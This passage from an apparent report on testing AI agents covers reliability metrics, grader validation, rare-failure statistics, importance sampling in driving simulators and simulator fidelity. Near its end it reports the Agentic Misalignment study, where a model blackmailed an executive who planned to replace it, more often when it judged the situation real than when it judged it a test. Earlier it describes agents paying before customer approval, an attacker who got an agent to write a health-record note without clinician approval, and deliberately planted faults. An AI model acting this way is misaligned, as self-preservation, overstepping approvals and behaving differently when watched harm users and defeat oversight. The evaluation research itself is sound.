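where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, an agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs has 45 possible groups of eight runs, and 9 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.2. It may seem simpler to raise the success rate of 0.9 to the eighth power, which gives 0.43. But that shortcut is too high on average. For an agent whose true success rate is 90%, pass^8 is 43%. Over many experiments with ten runs each, the shortcut averages 55%, and the estimator averages 43%.

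In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4o handled about 61% of simulated retail requests correctly on a single try, but its pass^8, the chance of handling the same request correctly on all eight tries, was only about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every request, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it was much better at some requests than at others.

The same effect makes pass^k easy to misread. For example, two ward agents could both be right 90% of the time on average. The first is right 90% of the time with every patient, while the second is always right with the half of patients who have healthy kidneys and right 80% of the time with the rest.

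- Even agent: pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%
- Uneven agent: pass^8 = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁸ ≈ 58%

The uneven agent looks more reliable, but both agents make about 100 errors with 1,000 patients. All of the uneven agent's errors fall on patients with poor kidney function, who are least able to clear extra potassium. However, the hospital can limit the uneven agent to patients with healthy kidneys, for whom it is always right. No such limit would help with the even agent. Testers should therefore report results for each group of patients as well as pass^k.

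More recent agents are still inconsistent. GPT-6 Sol attempted 50 payment tasks three times each and achieved strict success in 92 of the 150 runs. It succeeded all three times on only 20 tasks. The other 32 successes came from at least 16 other tasks, since none of those had more than two, so the model succeeded at least once on at least 36 tasks.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) similarly divides questions by how a model answers them in several wordings. A question is *reliable* if the model answers every wording correctly, *brittle* if it answers only some correctly, and *absent* if it answers none correctly. A second check might fix brittle cases, but absent ones need a better model or a person.

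*SEATauBench* (2026) uses another summary, pass^k divided by the success rate on a single try. A result of 1 means repeated attempts always agree. But an agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half also scores 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the success rate.

Models can be inconsistent even on very easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. All five got at least one right answer in every group, so they failed through inconsistency rather than inability.

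Part of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent tries with a 97% chance of success each would all succeed only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so 86% is not an estimate of reliability on easy questions in general. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a hospital might expect more errors from an agent that reads scanned charts than from one that reads typed records.

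### Severity and near misses

Severity-weighted loss gives each kind of error a weight for the harm it could do. If an agent makes nᵢ errors of kind i with weight sᵢ in N orders, the loss per order is

L = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂ + …) / N.

Suppose two agents each place 10,000 orders. Agent A delivers 100 doses late and makes no other mistake. Agent B delivers 20 late and orders one overdose that could kill. If a late dose has a weight of 1 and the overdose a weight of 50, A's total is 100 and B's is 70, so B looks safer. If the overdose has a weight of 1,000, B's total is 1,020 and A looks safer. The result depends on the weights, so a hospital should set them before the test and explain them.

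Chance is the more serious problem, because after one overdose in 10,000 orders, the 95% interval for the expected number of overdoses runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. With a weight of 1,000, Agent B's total could be anywhere from about 45 to 5,600. A single weighted score doesn't show this uncertainty, so testers should list the severe errors separately, with their own interval.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give some information sooner. In the payment tasks, 8 of Qwen3.8-27B's 14 invalid successes involved an attempt to act before the customer had approved. The payment system rejected these attempts and no money moved, but a developer should want to know about them because a less strict one might have accepted them.

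Near misses predict accidents only if the two have the same causes. For example, most of a payment agent's near misses might be attempts to pay too early, which any bank would reject, while the real danger is a payment to the wrong supplier, which a bank wouldn't notice. The number of recorded near misses also rises when a company improves its logging, and staff may stop reporting them if managers reward a low count.

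### Interventions, recovery and referral

The number of human interventions shows how much help an agent needs, but it also depends on the person helping. A cautious pharmacist may cancel twice as many orders as a tired one, even when the agent's orders are equally good.

The usual measure for self-driving cars is the number of *disengagements*, the times when a test driver takes over or the software hands back control. For years, companies testing in California filed annual disengagement reports, which journalists used to rank them. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are unsure, and they do so every 1,000 miles on crowded city streets. Another tells its drivers to wait until a crash seems close, and they take over every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. The second company looks ten times safer, though its cars may be more dangerous. Publishing the ranking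 also rewards companies whose drivers intervene late. Disengagement counts are more useful for comparing one company's results over time, if the roads and instructions stay the same and engineers work out which disengagements prevented a crash.

Recovery matters because an agent can't avoid every error, and some errors come from its tools. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Synthetic Tool-Return Fault Injection for AI Agents* (2026) summarises research in which agents accepted corrupted results from their tools in more than a third of cases, and in 68% of cases for web search. The agents often repeated the false information even when they had recognised that it conflicted with something else. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench* argues that benchmarks should test whether an agent survives the kinds of failure that break real workflows, as well as whether it reaches the correct final state. The argument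 is sound, although Postman sells software tools for this market.

The agent with the higher recovery rate can still be the worse one. An agent that makes 100 errors and repairs 90 has a recovery rate of 90% and leaves 10 errors, while one that makes 8 errors and repairs 4 has a rate of only 50% but leaves 4. Testers can avoid this problem by giving both agents the same injected faults and by also counting the unrepaired errors. They also need to check what happened before the repair, because a repair can come too late to prevent a violation, as the refund did in the $60 example.

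Sometimes the right decision is not to act. In the payment tasks of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), an agent should reject a charge to a frozen account or one without enough funds, and leave the business records unchanged. An agent that crashes also leaves the records unchanged, so unchanged records don't prove that the agent decided correctly. A test of the ward agent should therefore also confirm that it told a doctor.

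Evaluating an agent's referrals takes two figures, the share of patients needing a doctor whom it refers and the share of its referrals that are unnecessary. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients need a doctor's decision, and the agent refers 100 patients, including 30 of those 40. It has caught 75% of the patients who needed a doctor, but 70% of its referrals were unnecessary. An agent that referred everyone would catch all 40 but would be useless because it would decide no cases itself. Referring more of the difficult cases also raises an agent's success rate on the cases it does decide, so a fair comparison of two agents has to include the patients they referred.

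### Who scores the test

Each of these figures depends on a judgment about what the agent did and whether it was right. To make that judgment, testers can check the final state of the system or use another language model or human reviewers.

Checking the final state is fast and gives the same answer every time. Vudathala (2026), in *Agentic AI Reliability*, recommends it because an agent's good final answer doesn't prove that it did the work correctly. Yao and colleagues wrote each of their customer-service tasks so that only one final database could be right, then compared the agent's database with it. They acknowledge that an agent can process a return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the rules but still produces the correct database. Zhao and colleagues closed this gap by checking the balance and approvals after each relevant change, and by accepting any sequence of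 actions that meets the requirements. That takes more work and still covers only what the software records, which doesn't include whether an agent explained a risk to a patient clearly.

A language model can judge such explanations, but it may get simple facts wrong. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing IDs, Voice Languages, and Agent Safety Rails* (2026) summarises an article, published by the software company Red Hat on 2 December, about attacks on agents that handled customer support, travel bookings and medical records. Verdicts from a judge based on the model Gemma 4 31B did not match the evidence in the database in 668 of 1,237 evaluations, or 54%, compared with an expected 50% for random yes-or-no verdicts.

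The judge's inputs may explain much of this disagreement. Garak, the open-source program that carried out the attacks, gives its judge the agent's output and a description of the attack. An agent can report a change that the database rejected, or make one without mentioning it, and a judge that reads only the output would be wrong in both cases. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't detect a change that the output doesn't mention. The disagreement count alone doesn't show whether the judge mainly missed violations or raised false alarms.

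The same tests also show that a good grader can give a misleading result if testers count every failed attack as a sign of safety, since some failures came from gaps in the test data. When the attacker could make only 10 requests, 84.6% of the agents' tool calls were invalid, nearly always because a patient or customer number was missing. With 50 requests, 55.8% were invalid. When calls in the 50-request runs returned valid data, the agents broke a policy 79% of the time. In one case, an attacker posing as a Dr Morgan got an agent to save a note in a health record without a clinician's approval.

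Human graders are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded programming work with the same scoring guide and showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when they graded the same work again. In a British clinical examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. The paper proposes examinations run by AI, so it may overemphasize human failings, and marking students differs from judging an agent's orders. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that its pharmacists agree with one another without checking.

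It makes sense for software to check whatever it can verify from the records, and for models and people to judge meaning. In *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, alokrm adds that a favourable judgement should never override a failed mandatory check. For example, an agent that exceeded the maximum dose should fail even if a judge praised its careful explanation.

### Validating the grader

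Zhao and colleagues tested their grading software before using it on any model. They confirmed that it accepted a complete reference solution for each task, then tested whether it would accept other valid solutions and reject runs with deliberate violations. They also changed facts in some tasks to check whether the verdict changed when it should. Business experts reviewed the tasks and the checks.

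The same approach works for models and people. Testers collect cases whose correct verdict a panel has agreed on, then measure how many wrong orders the grader catches and how many right orders it flags by mistake. If q is the share of orders the grader flags, t is the share of wrong orders it catches, and f is the share of right orders it wrongly flags, the corrected error rate is

(q − f) / (t − f).

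Suppose a model judge flags 60 of the ward agent's 5,000 orders, or 1.2%. In the validation set, it flagged 80 of 100 wrong orders and 10 of 1,000 right ones. The corrected error rate is (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.25%. That is roughly 13 wrong orders instead of 60, so most of the flags are probably false alarms.

When failures are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate, f. With 10 false alarms in 1,000 correct orders, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.5%, the agent made about 44 wrong orders. At 1.8%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the flags could all be false alarms. The hospital should therefore have pharmacists read all 60 flagged orders. If they find 11 that are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of wrong orders, the agent made about 14. Uncertainty in the 80% gives a range of only 13 to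 15, not counting sampling error.

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes on live orders at about the same rate as in the validation set. The judge's error rate can also differ between agents. If Agent A gets 2% of orders wrong and the judge catches 90% of those errors, its measured error rate is 1.8%. If Agent B gets 3% wrong but writes such persuasive explanations that the judge catches only half, its measured error rate is 1.5%, so it appears more accurate than Agent A. Testers should therefore validate the judge on orders from each agent they compare.

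Pharmacists need a similar check, and raw agreement between them can be misleading. If two pharmacists each marked a random 5% of orders as wrong, they would still agree on 90.5% of the orders. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two pharmacists agree on 93% of orders, their kappa is only about 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They should discuss the orders they disagree on and settle on a clearer definition of a wrong order before anyone uses their verdicts to validate a model.

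### Measures that predict harm

A measurement can be accurate without showing whether decisions are safe. Doctors once gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of those beats were more likely to die. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed the beats but increased deaths. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. An agent trained to have fewer near misses or a higher pass^k could likewise score better while doing more harm, for instance by leaving difficult patients untreated.

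To establish which measures indicate safety, researchers would have to show which ones predict harm after release. They could record all eight for many agents before release, publish the results, and then count injuries and losses per 100,000 decisions in use. A measure would be worth using if agents that scored better on it later did less harm, and especially if improving an agent's score reduced the harm it did. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation compares forecasts with later use, but it forecasts how often a grader flags a response, not how often someone gets hurt.

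Such a study would be difficult. Developers don't release the agents that score worst, so the study would miss the range of scores where a measure might be most informative. Monitors and pharmacists prevent some of the harm, so a dangerous agent could have a better record than a safe one if its ward were more careful. Serious harm is also rare. If one agent seriously injured one patient per 10,000 orders and another injured two, researchers would need about 235,000 orders from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A ward that makes 20,000 such decisions a month would take about a year to produce that many, and the developer would probably have updated both agents by then.

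## Whether testing can reveal rare failures before release

Counting injuries after release is slow and only works once people have been hurt. A hospital would rather know beforehand how likely its AI ward agent is to order a fatal dose of potassium. Such orders should be rare enough that most tests will end without one, so the hospital first needs to know how much it can conclude from a test with no failures.

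### What a clean record proves

Let each trial fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

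p ≈ 3/n.

If the ward agent places 10,000 test orders without a fatal dose, its true rate of fatal orders could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a ward that makes 20,000 such decisions a month, that would be six fatal orders. The true rate may well be zero, but this test can't distinguish a perfect agent from one that orders a fatal dose once in 10,000 decisions. If the agent places one fatal order during the test, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000. Sifakis's target of one failure in 10⁸ hours would take 300 million failure-free hours to demonstrate, or about 34,000 years.

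The rule also requires independent trials. If the 10,000 orders came from only 50 simulated patients, and the orders for one patient tend to pass or fail together, the hospital may have the equivalent of little more than 50 independent trials. The limit for 50 trials is about 6%.

### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. In 2016, Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

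Other questions take even longer to answer:

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

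A car that really is 20% safer than a human driver has an 80% chance of passing the test in the last row. To be likely to pass the test in the first row, a car must be much safer than that. One that is only as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

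All the miles also have to come from the same system. If a company took 12.5 years to drive them and updated its software every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. If nobody died, the company could pool the miles to put an upper limit on the average death rate across all 150 versions. But that average would be a poor guide to the newest version, whose own miles would only rule out death rates more than 150 times the human one. An update can also break behaviour that used to be safe, as happened to the planner in *ContinualDrive*.

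Miles driven before a software update still count as evidence if the company can show that the update doesn't affect what those miles tested. A new parking routine that runs only below five miles an hour probably doesn't invalidate the motorway record, but a retrained planner could change any decision. The company can run the new planner on old recordings to find where it would act differently. The company then has to simulate what would have happened next.

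### Making hazards more common

Most test miles are uneventful, so testers can save time by making dangerous situations more frequent and then correcting for the change. This is *importance sampling*. If a situation x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, its result gets the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failed tests divided by the number of tests.

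Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one in 10,000 of an autonomous car's trips, and the car crashes in one in 100 of these encounters. If nothing else causes crashes, the crash rate is one per million trips. Ordinary random sampling estimates this rate with a relative error (the standard error divided by the rate) of about 1/√k, where k is the expected number of crashes in the sample. Estimating the rate with a relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes, or about 100 million trips.

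The tester now puts the pedestrian into half of the simulated trips. One trip in 200 ends in a crash, so 20,000 trips produce about 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, and the estimate is

100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The answer and its relative error are the same as before, with one five-thousandth of the trips.

The tester's knowledge of the hazards limits the accuracy of the estimate. For example, unlit trailers across the lane might cause another crash per million trips, making the true rate two per million. If the tester hasn't thought of this hazard and the simulator contains no such trailers, the tester will still report one per million, however many trips the simulator runs.

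Even if the simulator includes trailers at their natural frequency, there is a 99% chance that the 10,000 trips without a pedestrian will include no trailer crash. The tester will then report one crash per million trips, with a 10% margin of error. In the other 1% of experiments, a trailer crash with a weight of about 2 will push the estimate to around 100 per million. Statisticians call the method *unbiased* because these results average out to the true rate over many experiments, but a tester who runs only one experiment will almost certainly get half that rate.

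The estimate will also be wrong if the assumed natural probability is wrong. If pedestrians really step out on one trip in 2,000, the crash rate from that hazard is five per million trips, but the weighted estimate will still be one per million. Running more trips would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Testers should therefore also report the unweighted result, one crash per 100 encounters, so that others can redo the calculation when better traffic data arrive.

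### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driving Intelligence Test, the University of Michigan simulation that exposed Autoware's roundabout fault, applies importance sampling to whole drives. Liu and colleagues describe four main steps.

1. The team builds simulated traffic from recorded driving. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, and the team adjusts the frequency of such errors until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.
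2. At every moment, the program considers each action u that each nearby car could take in the current situation s. It multiplies the natural probability of the action by the estimated chance that the action would lead to a crash with the car under test. The sum of these products is that car's *criticality*.
3. If any car has a criticality above zero, the program picks the car with the highest and makes its dangerous actions more likely. All the others continue to drive naturally.
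4. At the end of the lap, the program gives the result a weight that undoes these changes:

W = ∏ₖ [P(uₖ | sₖ) / q(uₖ | sₖ)],

where P is the natural probability of the chosen action at step k and q is its probability in the test. For example, if a driver would naturally cut in with probability 1 in 10,000 and the program raises this to 1 in 10, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 1/1,000. Off-policy evaluation in hospitals uses the same kind of product and suffers when the weights vary widely. Here the tester chooses q and changes one car's behaviour at critical moments only, so most of the factors equal 1.

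The estimated chance of a crash in step 2 comes from a model of human driving, because the program can't predict how the car under test will react. If the car fails in situations a human would handle easily, the program won't steer the traffic towards them. The final estimate can still be unbiased, but only if every action that might cause a crash has some chance of happening. Liu and colleagues say they mix natural and dangerous behaviour, which would ensure this. But their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, with a weight of 3,000, which is too large to be a share of a mixture. Other testers would need the code to check what the program does.

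The method comes from a 2021 paper by the same group, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Feng, Sun and colleagues extended it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which a neural network learns which dangerous manoeuvres the other cars should make. Reinforcement learning trains a network by rewarding good results, but it learns very slowly here because almost nothing in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash occurs. The dense version deletes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones. Feng and colleagues found that traffic trained this way made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

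In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported results for Autoware, which had also failed their Behavioral Competency Test. Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps, which took some 936 hours on rented servers. Its estimated crash rate was about one crash every 330 miles (3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile), compared with about one every 330,000 miles for Michigan's drivers.

The test also revealed why some of the crashes happened. When Autoware had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't slow down for a driver who was clearly about to cut in, and reacted only once the other car was in its path. This caused several collisions. At a junction, it stopped halfway through a left turn and blocked the traffic because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, a limitation that Autoware's manual already mentioned.

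The experiment is weaker evidence that the method can find rare failures than the thousandfold difference suggests, because Autoware crashes so often that ordinary sampling would work too. Simulating about 33,000 miles of unmodified traffic would produce 100 crashes and a relative error of 10%, and would also be a good check on the weighted estimate. A convincing demonstration would use a car as safe as a human driver. Ordinary sampling would then need about 33 million miles for the same precision, so the method would save much more time.

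The comparison with human drivers also depends on the simulated traffic. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, but the team had used crash data to tune the simulated drivers' errors, so the two rates should be close. The simulation also counts impacts below five miles an hour, many of which real drivers never report. This hardly matters when a system crashes a thousand times as often as human drivers, but it could change whether a car with a crash rate near theirs is judged safer or less safe than they are. Autoware again didn't have to detect other road users itself, so the estimate leaves out every crash that begins with a failure to detect one.

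### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues say that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened with no unusual conditions, which is a reason not to test only rare situations. Their source is Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), but its text doesn't give that percentage. It says about 5% of the crashes happened near road works or an earlier incident, and 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93%, which may be where the figure comes from.

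On that reading, "no unusual conditions" is a narrow category. Abdel-Aty and Ding count weather and light separately, and 11% of the crashes happened in rain and 3.5% at dawn or dusk. Treating those as unusual could lower the 93% to about 79%. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved driver-assistance systems, which need a human driver at all times. The other 1,099 involved cars with more advanced automation, but a person was driving some of these when they crashed.

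The mixture particularly affects the result for road works. Crashes near road works or an earlier incident made up 5% of the total for automated vehicles and only 1.3% for human-driven cars. The share was 7.48% higher for driver assistance than for the more advanced systems. If that means percentage points, as the other figures suggest, the share for the advanced systems was only about 1.4%, almost the same as for human drivers.

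The share of crashes that happen in a given condition is also a poor measure of risk unless one knows how much of the driving took place in that condition. If 0.1% of miles were unusual and 7% of crashes happened there, an unusual mile would be about 75 times as dangerous as an ordinary one. Abdel-Aty and Ding didn't have mileage for each condition, so they compared crashes with other crashes. They found that the odds of dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high in crashes of the advanced systems as in matched human crashes, which doesn't mean that the cars are 5.25 times as likely to crash at dusk. In the full data, dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes than of the human drivers' (3.5% compared with 4.9%).

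The finding is still a good reason to test ordinary driving, because rare failures can occur in ordinary conditions. Autoware's roundabout fault, for example, appeared in fair weather. Testers who made only storms and road works more frequent would have missed it. The Driving Intelligence Test can find such failures because it changes what an ordinary car does on an ordinary road.

### Waymo's average and its freeway failures

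Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, though with paying passengers and over many software versions. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Chance alone could change a count of 185 by roughly 15% either way, which is too little to explain the difference.

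The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with fewer miles when it compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. For all crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts the rate 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study was possible only because Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

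The evidence is weaker for the worst outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over the whole distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that the cars are as safe. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

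On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, barring the same cars from the state's freeways and calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

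The crash record and the ban are consistent. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, as Fortune reported that month, so they added nothing to the injury count. Even a dangerous weakness could go unnoticed in that count. If Waymo's cars met a closed freeway lane once every 100,000 miles and injured someone in one of every 500 such encounters, they would add about five injury crashes to the other 185 over 271 million miles, too few to distinguish from chance variation. Yet each passing car would pose a serious risk to anyone working behind the cones.

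A regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on city streets can rely mainly on the average. To decide about freeways, it needs freeway results that include closures. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without an entry. Collecting that many in real traffic would be slow, but closures are common enough to be on any scenario list, and a simulator can vary the cones, signs, lighting and police cars. The weights matter less here, because a car that drives into one in 50 simulated closures needs fixing however often closures occur on real roads.

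### Language-model agents

Testers can use importance sampling on a software agent when they know how often a hazard occurs. For example, a payment agent's bank has logs of every timeout, so testers can cause timeouts in half of their runs and then weight any duplicate payments to match the natural timeout rate. The estimated rate of duplicate payments will be about as accurate as the logs, until the bank changes its systems.

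Many other hazards have no known frequency. An odd combination of an old email, a misnamed file and an ambiguous request might lead the agent to pay the wrong supplier, but nobody has thought to define such combinations, so they haven't been counted. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, doesn't require these probabilities, but it can't measure the rarest behaviour.

Another language model could supply the missing probabilities, since it assigns one to every possible text. But these are estimates, and they are likely to be least accurate for strange texts, which matter most here. Small differences in the probability of each word also multiply across a message. If the test makes each word of a 200-word message 5% more likely than it would naturally be, the whole message becomes about 17,000 times as likely. A few messages with very large weights could then dominate the overall estimate.

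Mathematical methods can estimate how often a language model produces a rare output if the distribution of inputs is specified exactly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling gave better estimates than plain random sampling in small transformers. But the inputs an agent receives in real use have no exactly specified distribution.

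Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do not use weights in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, and how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. They then extend this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This approach is more promising for agents because it needs only a representative sample of queries. However, it can't forecast a hazard unrelated to the trend, like the unlit trailer in the driving example.

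Neither method suits deliberate attacks, because their frequency depends on whether they work. A malicious instruction that no invoice contains today may appear in thousands next week if criminals learn that it gets them paid. Testers can instead report how many attempts a skilled attacker needed and how much money the agent then lost.

For accidental failures, a developer could check such forecasts on an agent that already handles a very large number of tasks. Testers would publish a forecast for a failure expected about once in a million tasks, based on perhaps 20,000 weighted runs. After 100 million real tasks, the developer should have seen about 100 such failures, enough to measure the true rate to within about 10%. The failure has to be one that software can confirm from records, such as a duplicate payment, because a language-model judge with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would flag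 about a million correct tasks, making the 100 failures hard to find. Forecasts within a factor of two of the true rate, for several kinds of failure and several releases, would be good evidence that the methods transfer. Repeated forecasts that were far too low would suggest that the testers were missing hazards.

Planting faults would be a faster way to find out whether testing can reveal rare failures. One team could choose a few rare conditions whose frequency is known and build an agent that fails only under them. A second team, not told the conditions, would then estimate the agent's failure rate. If its estimates were usually too low, the method should not be trusted to rule out natural faults. Accurate estimates would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, since faults that people design may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

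## Whether a test can be both realistic and safely contained

The features that make a test realistic are often the ones that let an agent do damage. If testers plant a fault in a payment agent and connect it to a real bank, it may send real money to a stranger. An imitation bank avoids that risk, but the agent may behave differently than it would with a real one, and the test would then predict poorly how it will act in real use.

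Tests have had problems with both realism and containment. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) report that benchmarks often fail to predict how models behave in deployment. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations during several cybersecurity tests.

### Measuring fidelity

A test environment's *fidelity* is how closely it reproduces the features of real use that affect behaviour. A driving simulator with realistic reflections still has poor fidelity if its brakes work better than a real car's. For the ward agent, the hospital's logo on the record screen probably doesn't matter, but a three-hour delay between a blood draw and its result does.

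Testers can measure fidelity with matched cases, running the same agent from the same starting conditions in the simulator and in reality. Suppose a driverless car faces 200 pedestrian cases in a simulator, then the same 200 on a track with a dummy:

| | Stops on the track | Hits the dummy on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in the simulator | 168 | 12 |
| Hits the pedestrian in the simulator | 12 | 8 |

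The failure rate is 10% in both environments, so the simulator appears accurate for estimating the overall rate. But it predicted only 8 of the 20 collisions on the track, so engineers who used it to decide what to fix would miss the other 12. Some of the disagreement may come from the car, if it behaves slightly differently each time. Running every case twice on the track would show how often two real runs disagree, and the simulator could be judged against that baseline.

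With several agents, testers can also calculate the correlation between simulated and real scores. Suppose five agents succeed in 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of simulated cases, and in 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% of real ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, though the simulator overstates every agent's success by 20 percentage points. The simulator could help a company choose the best of the five agents, but not decide whether that agent is good enough.

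Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested nine navigation models on a robot in a real space and in a virtual copy made by scanning that space. With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. The models had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which the simulator allowed and the real world didn't. Changing the settings raised the correlation to 0.84. With only nine models, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.4 to 0.97. The team had also tuned the simulator to improve this correlation, so a new set of models would be a stricter test.

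A simulator's results can be compared with a real run of the same case only where the real run is safe. A dummy can stand in for a child on a test track, but a hospital can't give a patient a fatal dose to check its simulator. It has to assume that if the simulator is accurate for small doses, it is also accurate for large ones.

### Doyle's catch

A related problem is that modern simulation and prototyping tools let a developer demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealised conditions. Real conditions are rarely ideal, and a system has to be robust enough to handle them. The control engineer John Doyle described this problem with David Alderson in 2010, and the safety researcher David Woods named it *Doyle's catch* in *The Risks of Autonomy* (2016).

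An AI agent that treats 50 simulated hospital patients correctly has shown that it can work when every record is complete and every result arrives on time. On a real ward, the laboratory sometimes runs late, staff forget to enter a patient's weight, or two patients share a surname. Testers can estimate how much these problems matter by adding them to the simulation gradually, for example by delaying blood results by one hour, then three, then six. An agent whose success rate falls from 98% to 95% over those steps is more robust than one whose rate falls to 60% at the first delay.

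### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A test can also poorly predict how a language model will behave in real use if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers have to separate whether a model can recognise a test when asked, whether it mentions the test unprompted, and whether recognising the test changes its behaviour. For example, a model may mention that it is being tested and behave no differently.

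In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random test and one random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those models are old now, and the experiment didn't examine whether recognising a test affected their behaviour.

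In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues compared a model's actions with its stated belief about whether its situation was real. Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at an invented company. It learned that an executive planned to replace it, and it found information it could use to blackmail him. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

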